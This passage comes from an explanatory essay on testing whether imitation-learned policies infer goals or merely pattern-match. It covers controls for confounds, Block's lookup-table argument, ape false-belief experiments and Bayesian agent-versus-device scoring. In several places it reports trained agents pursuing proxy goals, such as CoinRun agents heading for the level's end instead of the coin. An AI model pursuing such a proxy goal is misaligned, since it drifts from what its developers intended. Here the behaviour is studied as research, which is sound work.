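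A learner can succeed in a new maze by exploring until it reaches the goal, without working out where the goal is or how to get there. To control for this, the experimenter can compare the learner's route with the shortest one, or look only at its choice at the first fork. A planner should usually choose correctly at a two-way fork, while a learner that explores at random will choose correctly about half the time.

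Sometimes the test changes the scene but hardly changes which actions are correct. If "right" is the correct move in 70 percent of trials and each of the other three directions is correct in 10 percent, a policy that always moves right scores 70 percent. Calculating its success rate separately for each correct direction and averaging the four rates lowers its score to 25 percent, the same as guessing. The Labyrinth experiment needs this scoring because most of its correct moves were up or right. The better solution is to place the goal equally often in each direction from the starting position, in both training and testing.

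### Answers the learner has already been given

A randomly generated test scene may already be in the training data. Only 192 three-by-three mazes without loops are possible, so 1,000 training mazes drawn at random would include more than 99 percent of them. Exact repeats are rarer with larger mazes, but a learner that interpolates may still solve a mirrored or slightly altered copy of a training maze without inferring the goal. The experimenter can search the training data for each test scene's closest match, run a lookup baseline, and reserve whole groups of similar layouts for the test.

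A benchmark's own training data can cause a related problem. *LIBERO-Plus* comes with more than 20,000 demonstrations that include new camera positions, lighting and extra objects. The extra objects and their positions don't overlap with the test set, but a policy trained on these demonstrations may still do well because it has practiced with the same types of change. The demonstrations don't include targets in new positions, because the developers' automatic method didn't produce reliable movements for them. Improvement on the other changes is therefore weak evidence that the policy can follow a moved target.

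The test input can also contain the answer. Lawson and colleagues describe a common way to train a policy that takes a goal as input, which is to use a later state from the same recording as the goal. If the expert is at (3,3) and the goal is the next recorded state, (4,3), the correct action must be "right", and the policy doesn't have to plan. This is legitimate in training, but if the experimenter takes the test goal from a recording of the expert solving the test, the goal may reveal part of the solution. Even a photograph of the finished task may show where the expert's arm ended up.

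When the learner must infer a goal from a demonstrator's actions, the experimenter should cut the recording before the demonstrator does anything that reveals the choice being tested. *Training-free Behavior Cloning* (2026), which predicts actions by continuing patterns found in stored demonstrations, states a suitable rule for what the system may use when it acts. It may use the demonstrations and what has happened so far, but not the rest of the new trial, an expert who supplies the answer, a reward, or a reference trajectory.

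### Policies that copy their last action

A learner may respond to a cue unrelated to the goal or the layout. The most studied example is its own previous action. This confound can bias a test toward either account, because a policy that relies on its previous action may look excellent on the expert's recordings but incapable when it acts by itself.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A cloned policy that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. It agrees with nearly all of the recordings, but on the road it waits for a light that only its own braking would turn on. If the designer covers the dashboard, the policy has to look at the road.

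"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" introduced a confound by adding the previous action to a policy's input, which in Atari games meant displaying it as a number on the screen. Policies with and without the previous action predicted the expert's held-out actions almost perfectly. But when they controlled the game, the policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to play as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better than the others but played worse.

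The same pattern had appeared in an earlier driving study, which de Haan and colleagues cite. A policy given the car's recent path predicted held-out actions better than one without it, but it had nearly twice as many collisions and covered about half the distance.

"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" uses interventions to find which inputs the expert's actions depend on. For example, if a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, turning it on and off by hand would show that the expert's braking doesn't depend on it. The method trains one network that can act with any combination of its inputs switched off. To find out which inputs matter, it either asks the expert what to do in states where the combinations lead to different actions, or runs the policy for each of several combinations and compares their rewards.

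Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) focused on the previous action as a confound in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. If a driver waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green, a policy that always repeats the previous action matches the driver at every moment except when the light changes. But when that policy controls the car, it never sets off. They argue that this problem arises when an expert's actions change slowly and the policy can infer the previous one from its input.

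One study tested for copying by training a small network to predict a policy's next action from only its previous nine actions. In six simulated robot tasks, the cloned policies were more predictable than the experts they had learned from. For a simulated humanoid, the network's average squared error was about 38 times larger for the expert than for the clone. More predictable clones also tended to earn less reward, and some clones trained to make a robot run never started to move.

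*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies a system's starting state to identify misleading cues, then hides them from the policy. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a cup always stands beside a bowl during training, so a robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl. An experimenter can expose this by moving only the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked to steer a policy toward the relevant parts of the image. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) provides a test for driving systems.

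More recent policies don't necessarily copy their past actions. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) reports that some recent diffusion policies use past actions too little, and that training them to predict past as well as future actions improved their performance. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) found that this did not always help, and that part of the benefit came from keeping the image encoder fixed. An experimenter therefore has to check each policy for copying.

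*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026), a preprint from the company SLING AI, reports both prediction error and flight results for a cloned policy that learned to fly a simulated drone through forests from about 5.5 million recorded frames. On held-out frames from the expert's flights, the median error in the policy's first planned velocity was 0.02 meters per second, but the policy failed all 60 missions when it flew the drone itself.

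To find out why, Lee replaced the policy's inputs one at a time with their values from another frame. Replacing the last command changed the policy's output by a median of 0.85 meters per second. Replacing the image or the goal changed it by only 0.01. The policy was mostly repeating its last command, which was nearly always close to the correct one on the expert's flights. When Lee withheld the last command, the policy used the drone's measured velocity in much the same way.

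The input swaps show that the policy barely used the goal or the camera image. Without them, its accurate predictions could have been mistaken for understanding of the task, and its failed missions for a memorizer's inability to cope with new forests. A swap can create an input that makes no physical sense, such as a fast-moving drone's speed paired with a stationary drone's image, so it is best to swap between frames that are otherwise similar.

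### Varied training examples create a different learner

Suppose a policy keeps returning to the cell where the apple used to be. After its developers train it further on demonstrations with the apple in many places, it begins to follow the apple. It may have learned to do so from the new demonstrations, so the change doesn't show that the policy had already learned about the apple before the further training.

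A few exceptions in training can change what an agent learns, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues found with reward-trained agents. With the standard training method, the mice went to the corner, a proxy for the cheese, until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 percent of the training levels. In another task, the cheese lay on a dish in most training levels, and separating the two in about 1 percent of levels was enough, similar to the 2 percent that helped in CoinRun. Testing agents trained with these exceptions can't show what agents trained without them learned.

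The experimenter has to test an unchanged copy of the original policy to find out what it learned. Examining the network's internal activity, as Zhang and colleagues did with pi0.5, also leaves the policy unchanged.

Further training can provide indirect evidence if the experimenter also gives the same new demonstrations to a policy that has never been trained on the task. If the original policy needs far fewer demonstrations before it follows the apple, its earlier training must have taught it something useful, though that might only be how to recognize an apple.

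### The controls in brief

| Confound | Account it wrongly favors | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The changed scene is hard to perceive | Pattern matching | Use equally unfamiliar scenes with the same best action |
| The learner knows the goal but can't reach it | Pattern matching | Test non-diagnostic levels, score the proxy goal, and tell the learner the true goal |
| Small errors add up | Pattern matching | Record single choices from states the experimenter sets |
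| The goal lies on the usual route | Inverse planning | Move the goal off the route or subtract a base rate |
| The learner finds the goal by searching | Inverse planning | Compare its route with the shortest one |
| The correct actions are mostly the same as before | Inverse planning | Score each action separately |
| Training included the test cases or near copies | Inverse planning | Reserve whole groups of layouts and run a lookup baseline |
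| The demonstrator's later actions reveal the answer | Inverse planning | Remove everything recorded after the choice |
| The learner copies its previous action | Inverse planning on recordings, pattern matching in use | Swap one input at a time |
| Further training changed the learner before the test | Either | Test an unchanged copy |

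## What counts as decisive evidence

Suppose a learner follows the apple when it moves, finds its way around new walls and passes every control. A skeptic could still reply that a large enough lookup table would have made the same choices. The skeptic could also write a rule after each test that fits the result without mentioning a goal. Philosophers and animal psychologists have argued for decades about how much these two replies prove.

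### A table that passes every test

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that would pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Only a finite number of conversations fit into an hour of typing, and Block imagines programmers listing every one in which the second speaker replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It searches again after each new sentence.

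This machine would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He extends the argument from conversation to all behavior. A robot whose senses have limited resolution can receive only a finite number of different inputs in a given time, so in principle a table could control it in every situation it might meet.

Applied to an imitation learner, the argument has three premises:

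1. A test of limited length can present only a finite number of distinguishable situations.
2. For each situation, a table could hold the action that a planner would choose.
3. The table would then act exactly as the planner does, but it would infer no goal.

No finite set of correct choices can therefore prove that a learner infers goals. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes Block's reasoning about conversation, arguing that the way Block's machine uses language counts against it, rather than its internal processing. That reply doesn't help in a grid, where the lookup table and the planner make the same moves.

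A complete state-action table is easy to build for a small grid. A five-by-five grid with three blocked cells has 1,062,600 arrangements, and a planner oracle could fill in the move for each one. Two bits are enough to record one of four moves, so the table would take up only about 266 kilobytes.

An imitation learner can fill in its state-action table only from the demonstrations, which contain no entry for an arrangement that the experimenter has held back. Block makes a related point with a player who faces two chess grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. The player's moves are brilliant, but the intelligence behind them is the grandmasters'. A learner that replays recorded actions relies on the expert's intelligence in the same way, and it has no recorded action to replay in a new arrangement.

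A network's size also limits how many state-action pairs it can memorize. In a ten-by-ten grid where any free cell may be a wall, there are about 3 × 10³³ arrangements of the agent, the apple and the walls. A network with ten million 32-bit parameters can store only 320 million bits. If it chose well in nearly all of a large random sample of those arrangements, it would have to be using something much shorter than a full table, such as a planning procedure or a good cue rule.

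Block's argument establishes that behavior can't logically prove goal inference, but it doesn't make a complete state-action table a likely explanation of how a particular network, with limited data and memory, handles new cases. Short rules are a more serious alternative to goal inference than a complete table is.

### A rule for every result

Animal psychologists have the same problem when they ask whether chimpanzees understand what others see and know. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, discuss an experiment in which someone hid food between a subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one. The subordinate was less likely to go for the food if the dominant had also watched it being hidden. The subordinate may have understood that the dominant knew where the food was, or it may have followed a rule to avoid food that was hidden while a dominant was present and facing it.

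Povinelli and Vonk argue that more experiments of this kind can't show whether chimpanzees have an idea of seeing. To infer that a rival has seen the food, a chimpanzee must first notice something observable, such as which way the rival is facing, and know how rivals usually behave after facing food. This knowledge is already enough to predict what the rival will do, with or without an idea of seeing. Replacing the dominant rival with another that was absent when the food was hidden doesn't help, because the same knowledge covers that case too. Povinelli and Vonk predict that researchers will keep adding controls indefinitely.

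The same argument applies to the apple grid. A planner has to register where the apple and the walls are, so someone can always write a rule that maps those positions directly to the planner's move.

Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, rejects two ways of choosing between competing explanations of an animal's behavior. One is to prefer the simpler explanation, but nobody has measured simplicity in a way that would show which is simpler for the animal. The other is to collect more observations, which helps only if one explanation accounts for them better than the other does. For example, if three animals snatch food from distracted rivals in three different ways, each may have learned a separate trick.

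### The goggles test

Heyes proposed an experiment in which a chimpanzee could not rely on familiar rules. The chimpanzee first wears two pairs of goggles, one at a time, that look alike from a distance except that one has red rims and the other blue. It can see through only one pair, and it never sees anyone else wearing either.

Next, the chimpanzee learns to find food by following the advice of whichever trainer was in the room when someone hid it. In occasional test trials, both trainers stay in the room, each wearing a different pair of goggles. The chimpanzee's reward doesn't depend on whom it follows in these trials, so it can't learn the answer from them. If it understands seeing, it should follow the trainer wearing the goggles that the chimpanzee itself could see through.

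Povinelli and Vonk suggested a version with buckets and stated two conditions for any such test. The cue must be arbitrary, and the subject must never have watched others behave in association with it. Otherwise the subject might already have a rule for that cue.

Kano and colleagues describe a test of this kind that Senju and colleagues ran with 18-month-old infants in 2011. Some infants wore an opaque blindfold, and others wore a trick blindfold that looked the same but let them see. All the infants then watched a video in which an actor saw an object being hidden, then put on a blindfold before the object disappeared. Only infants who had worn the opaque blindfold looked toward the old hiding place, as though they expected the actor to search there.

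Kano, Krupenye and colleagues tested 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action* (2019). Each ape had experience with a cloth barrier that was either opaque or see-through at close range. In a video, an actor watched a character put an object in one of two boxes, then went behind a barrier that looked the same. The character moved the object to the other box, then took it away. When the actor returned and reached between the boxes, apes that knew the barrier as opaque looked longer at the first box. The other apes showed no clear preference.

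The evidence is modest. Only 30 of the apes looked at either box, and the difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.033. The apes' first looks did not differ between the groups. Researchers studying people have also had trouble replicating earlier results with this version of the video task, in which the actor misses both the move and the removal.

Heyes objected in 2014 that the infants with the trick blindfold may have found the blindfold in the video less distracting, which would have made them more likely to notice the object disappear. Kano and colleagues checked for this in apes and found no difference in attention to the object's movements. To address two of Heyes's other objections, they also used unfamiliar cloth and had the same experimenters perform the same actions for both groups.

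A harder objection to answer is that an ape might learn only that the barrier blocks a line of sight, then apply a rule that agents search where they last had a clear line to an object. Kano and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but point out that the original rule, that agents search where they last saw something, can't easily explain why two groups reacted differently to the same video. In *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, Andrews argues that Povinelli and Vonk's proposed experiment is open to their own criticism, and recommends testing whether animals look for explanations of strange behavior rather than whether they can predict behavior.

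Results from other tests are mixed. Chimpanzees failed versions in which they had to beg from a person or follow a person's gaze. But in *The goggles experiment*, Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015) found that chimpanzees competing for food preferred to steal from behind a screen they knew to be opaque. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports a negative result. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* claims strong evidence against the skeptics, although the ravens did not account for the limited view through a particular peephole. In 2020, Povinelli wrote that his earlier optimism about such experiments "requires considerable dampening".

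An experimenter could build a similar test for an imitation learner. Suppose separate recordings show that striped tiles stop a rolling ball and dotted tiles do not, but no recording shows the expert near either kind. The experimenter puts a row of either kind across the direct path to the apple. A planner that has learned what the tiles do should go around the striped ones and straight over the dotted ones. A learner with a rule for each familiar kind of wall has no rule for either kind of tile.

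### What an after-the-fact rule costs

A skeptic can still attribute a success in this test to pattern matching by adding a rule after seeing the result, such as "go around anything that stops a ball". But if the skeptic would have added a different rule for a different result, the pattern-matching account did not predict the result.

A skeptic who can explain any action by proposing a memorized rule for it makes no specific prediction, and a likelihood ratio takes this into account. Suppose an experimenter runs ten different tests with four possible actions in each. The planning account gives its predicted action a probability of 0.9, while the skeptic's account in effect gives each action a probability of 0.25 before the test. If the learner takes the predicted action in all ten tests, the likelihood ratio in favor of planning is (0.9/0.25)¹⁰, or about 366,000 to 1.

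A rule that the skeptic states before the tests avoids this penalty. If it predicts all ten results as confidently as the planning account does, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the tests don't favor either account. But the rule must then handle moved apples, dead ends and tiles the expert never touched. As it improves, its answers become more like those of an amortized planner, leaving fewer differences in behavior to test.

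### Scoring planners against fixed policies

The agent-device calculation described at the beginning turns this into a score. Orseau and colleagues consider many possible goals and many possible fixed policies, rather than one of each. For a recorded path $\tau$, they calculate

$$M_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_{g} w_g\, P(\tau \mid g), \qquad M_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} w_d\, P(\tau \mid d)$$

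Here $g$ is a goal that a planner might pursue, $d$ is a fixed policy, and each weight $w$ is the probability of that goal or policy before the test. The weights in each sum add up to one. If agents and devices are equally likely at first, the probability that the path came from an agent is

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{M_{\text{agent}}(\tau)}{M_{\text{agent}}(\tau) + M_{\text{device}}(\tau)}$$

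A set that includes a policy for every possible path must divide its probability among all of them, so it gains little support when one of them fits. The skeptic above faced the same problem.

Langosco and colleagues checked the method on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid, not on paths from trained networks. Some paths went to the goal in its usual place, some went to the old place after the goal had moved, and some went to the goal wherever it was. The rest came from the simulated policy described earlier, which can follow only one route and moves at random until it reaches that route. The middle columns give the negative log-probability, so lower is better.

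| Scripted path | Agents | Devices | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old place after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Knows only one route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method correctly classified competent travel to the wrong place as goal-directed. Its result on the memorized route, a scripted random walk of 50 steps, is less convincing. Guessing at random among four moves for 50 steps gives a negative log-probability of 69.3, so the device models did about as well as guessing, and the method favored them only because the agent models did worse. Orseau and colleagues got a similar result for 100 random steps, with 141.6 for devices and 144.1 for agents, when guessing would score 138.6. Experimenters should always include random guessing in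 the comparison, because "not an agent" may only mean that none of the models fits.

The result also depends on which agents and devices the experimenter includes. In one of Orseau and colleagues' examples, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another. Devices scored 64.5, where a lower score means a better fit. Agents scored 92.1 if they had to keep one goal and 30.3 if they could change it, so the path looked like an agent's only when the experimenter included agents that could change goals.

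In both studies, the devices had no access to position, so neither comparison included a position memorizer, the main rival in tests of imitation. For an imitation learner, the experimenter should add the lookup baselines and cue rules, fit each to the training demonstrations, and calculate how well it predicts the learner's choices in the test. The experimenter should do the same with the planners, including those with proxy goals.

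This works in a small grid with a short list of goals. Langosco and colleagues warn that it is hard in general to choose sensible prior weights for goals, and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in large environments.

### A worked example

Suppose there are four actions, and the planning and recall accounts predict different ones in every trial. Each gives its own prediction a probability of 0.9 and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the other three actions, so that each of those gets 1/30. When the learner makes the planner's choice, the likelihood ratio in favor of planning is

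$$\frac{0.9}{1/30} = 27$$

When it makes the memorizer's choice, the ratio is 1/27. If the learner makes the planner's choice in eight of ten independent trials and the memorizer's in two, the combined ratio is

$$27^{8} \times 27^{-2} = 27^{6} = 387{,}420{,}489$$

This is about 387 million to 1. Someone who initially thought recall was a thousand times more likely than planning should still end up favoring planning by about 387,000 to 1.

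The ratio compares only these two accounts, and neither fits very well. A planner that errs at random one time in ten would produce this split, with both errors matching the memorizer, about 2 percent of the time. A learner that plans in 80 percent of trials and recalls in the rest makes the observed choices about seven times more probable than planning alone does. That comparison favors the mixture because the 80 percent was chosen to fit the result, but when averaged over all possible proportions, the mixture still makes the choices about twice as probable. Two exceptions in ten trials are therefore a reason to consider a network like pi0.5, which seems to have two competing ways of choosing an action.

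### Ten trials or one trial ten times

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the trials are independent. Suppose all ten trials use the same walls and starting cell, with small differences in color, and the learner makes the planner's choice every time. Multiplying would give 27¹⁰, or about 206 trillion to 1. But a policy that makes a choice once will probably make it again in a nearly identical scene, whether it plans or recalls. If the nine repetitions are equally probable under both accounts, their probabilities cancel and the ratio remains 27.

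Real trials usually fall between these extremes. Statisticians estimate how many independent trials a group of similar ones is worth with the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of trials and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them. With ten trials and a correlation of 0.9, the group is worth 1.1 independent trials. As a rough guide, even ten choices in favor of planning would then give a ratio of only about 37 to 1.

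Many robot experiments test too few distinct tasks. In the swap test described earlier, pi0.5 made 200 attempts across only five tasks. The repetitions measure its success on those five tasks precisely but provide little evidence about how it would do on a sixth. An experimenter learns more from one attempt at each of 50 different layouts than from 50 attempts at one layout.

Two networks trained on the same data may learn different things, so even many trials on one network show only what that network learned. Langosco and colleagues repeated their training with different random starting values and found the same kind of behavior each time, which makes it less likely that they had tested an unusual network.

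### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a different kind of test. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Suppose the experimenter reverses the controls in the apple grid, so that "left" moves the agent right. A planner that knows this will choose "left" to reach an apple on its right, while a memorizer will keep choosing "right".

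It matters a great deal whether a trained network has to adapt at once or can be retrained first. If retraining is allowed, the experimenter can record the expert in the grid with reversed controls and train the learner on the new recordings. Even a lookup table will then pass, because it will store the actions of an expert who has already adapted. In learning from reward, the training process can discover which actions now work without an expert, so adaptation after retraining is more informative about the whole system of network and training, though it still doesn't show whether the trained network plans.

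To adapt at once, the learner has to find out that the controls have changed. The criterion in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) allows for this by referring to systems that would adapt "if they were aware" of the different influence. A policy that sees only the current image can't know about the reversal before it moves and won't remember the result afterward, so its failure to adapt would not be evidence for or against its having a goal.

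A fair test gives the learner its recent moves and their results as input. The training demonstrations could reverse left and right in some levels and up and down in others. The experimenter would then reverse both at once. A learner that adapts should make a few wrong moves and then compensate, without further training. It might still do this with a rule such as "if a move goes the wrong way, use the opposite one from now on", so the test also needs walls and moved apples.

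Of the two readings, only immediate adaptation tests whether a cloned policy itself uses a goal. The rats' behavior in the food-pellet experiment was informative for the same reason, since they pressed the lever less without having had any chance to learn from its new consequences.

### What behavior cannot settle

No behavioral test, however many trials it has, can distinguish two amortized planners that give the same action for every possible input, even if they compute that action differently. One might first work out where the apple is, store that location as its goal, and use it to choose a route, while the other goes from the image to the action without representing the goal separately.

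Someone who wants to know whether a network infers a goal, in the sense of representing it and using it to choose actions, needs to distinguish the networks, even though predicting what they will do doesn't require it. The question about goals has the same form as Block's general claim that two systems can behave alike in every possible situation and still differ in whether they are intelligent, because they process information differently.

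Altering a network's internal state can provide some of the missing evidence. An experimenter would find the pattern of activity that changes with the apple's position, then replace it with the pattern for another cell without changing the image. If the network stores its goal separately, the agent should go to the other cell, from many starting positions and around walls that block the direct path. Similar-sized changes to unrelated patterns should not have this effect. The taxi model's goal compass passed a simpler version of this test, since the taxi followed the compass when researchers changed its direction. But the compass gives only a direction, not a destination or a planned route.

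Finding information about a goal inside a network isn't decisive evidence that the network pursues that goal. The agents in CoinRun had one output that chose actions and another, the critic, that estimated future reward and helped train the first. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's estimates for 950 images. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference. In the test with the passable end wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent went through it. An experimenter who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have expected the agent to stay at the wall.

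Alterations can also mislead, since they may produce a state that would never occur in normal use, like the mismatched inputs in the drone experiment. If no single alteration redirects the agent, the network may have no separate goal, or the experimenter may have altered the wrong part of it.

### Grades of evidence

Evidence for pattern matching also ranges from weak to strong. A low success score is weak evidence because many other problems can cause one. The evidence is stronger when the learner succeeds in equally unfamiliar control scenes but makes the same mistakes as the lookup baseline in the diagnostic ones. For example, the diffusion policy tended to repeat one recorded reach when the cup was between two positions.

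The table grades evidence for goal inference, from weakest to strongest. Each grade assumes that the experimenter has used the relevant controls.

| Grade | Evidence | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | The learner succeeds in scenes like those in training | Any of the policies, including exact recall |
| Weak | It succeeds in new scenes, but nobody has tested a lookup baseline on them | Recall from similar scenes |
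| Moderate | It follows a moved goal or a changed instruction | A cue rule |
| Fairly strong | It also replans when the layout changes, in varied scenes where lookup baselines and cue rules chosen in advance fail | A better rule, or an amortized planner with no separate goal |
| Strong | With the scene fixed, it acts on the goal implied by a demonstrator's earlier actions, even when copying those actions would give a different choice | A learned shortcut from earlier actions to the right choice |
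| Strongest | Its choices match predictions made in advance for new kinds of change, in several separately trained networks, and altering an internal goal state redirects it competently | A far-fetched rule or table that happens to agree in every case tested |
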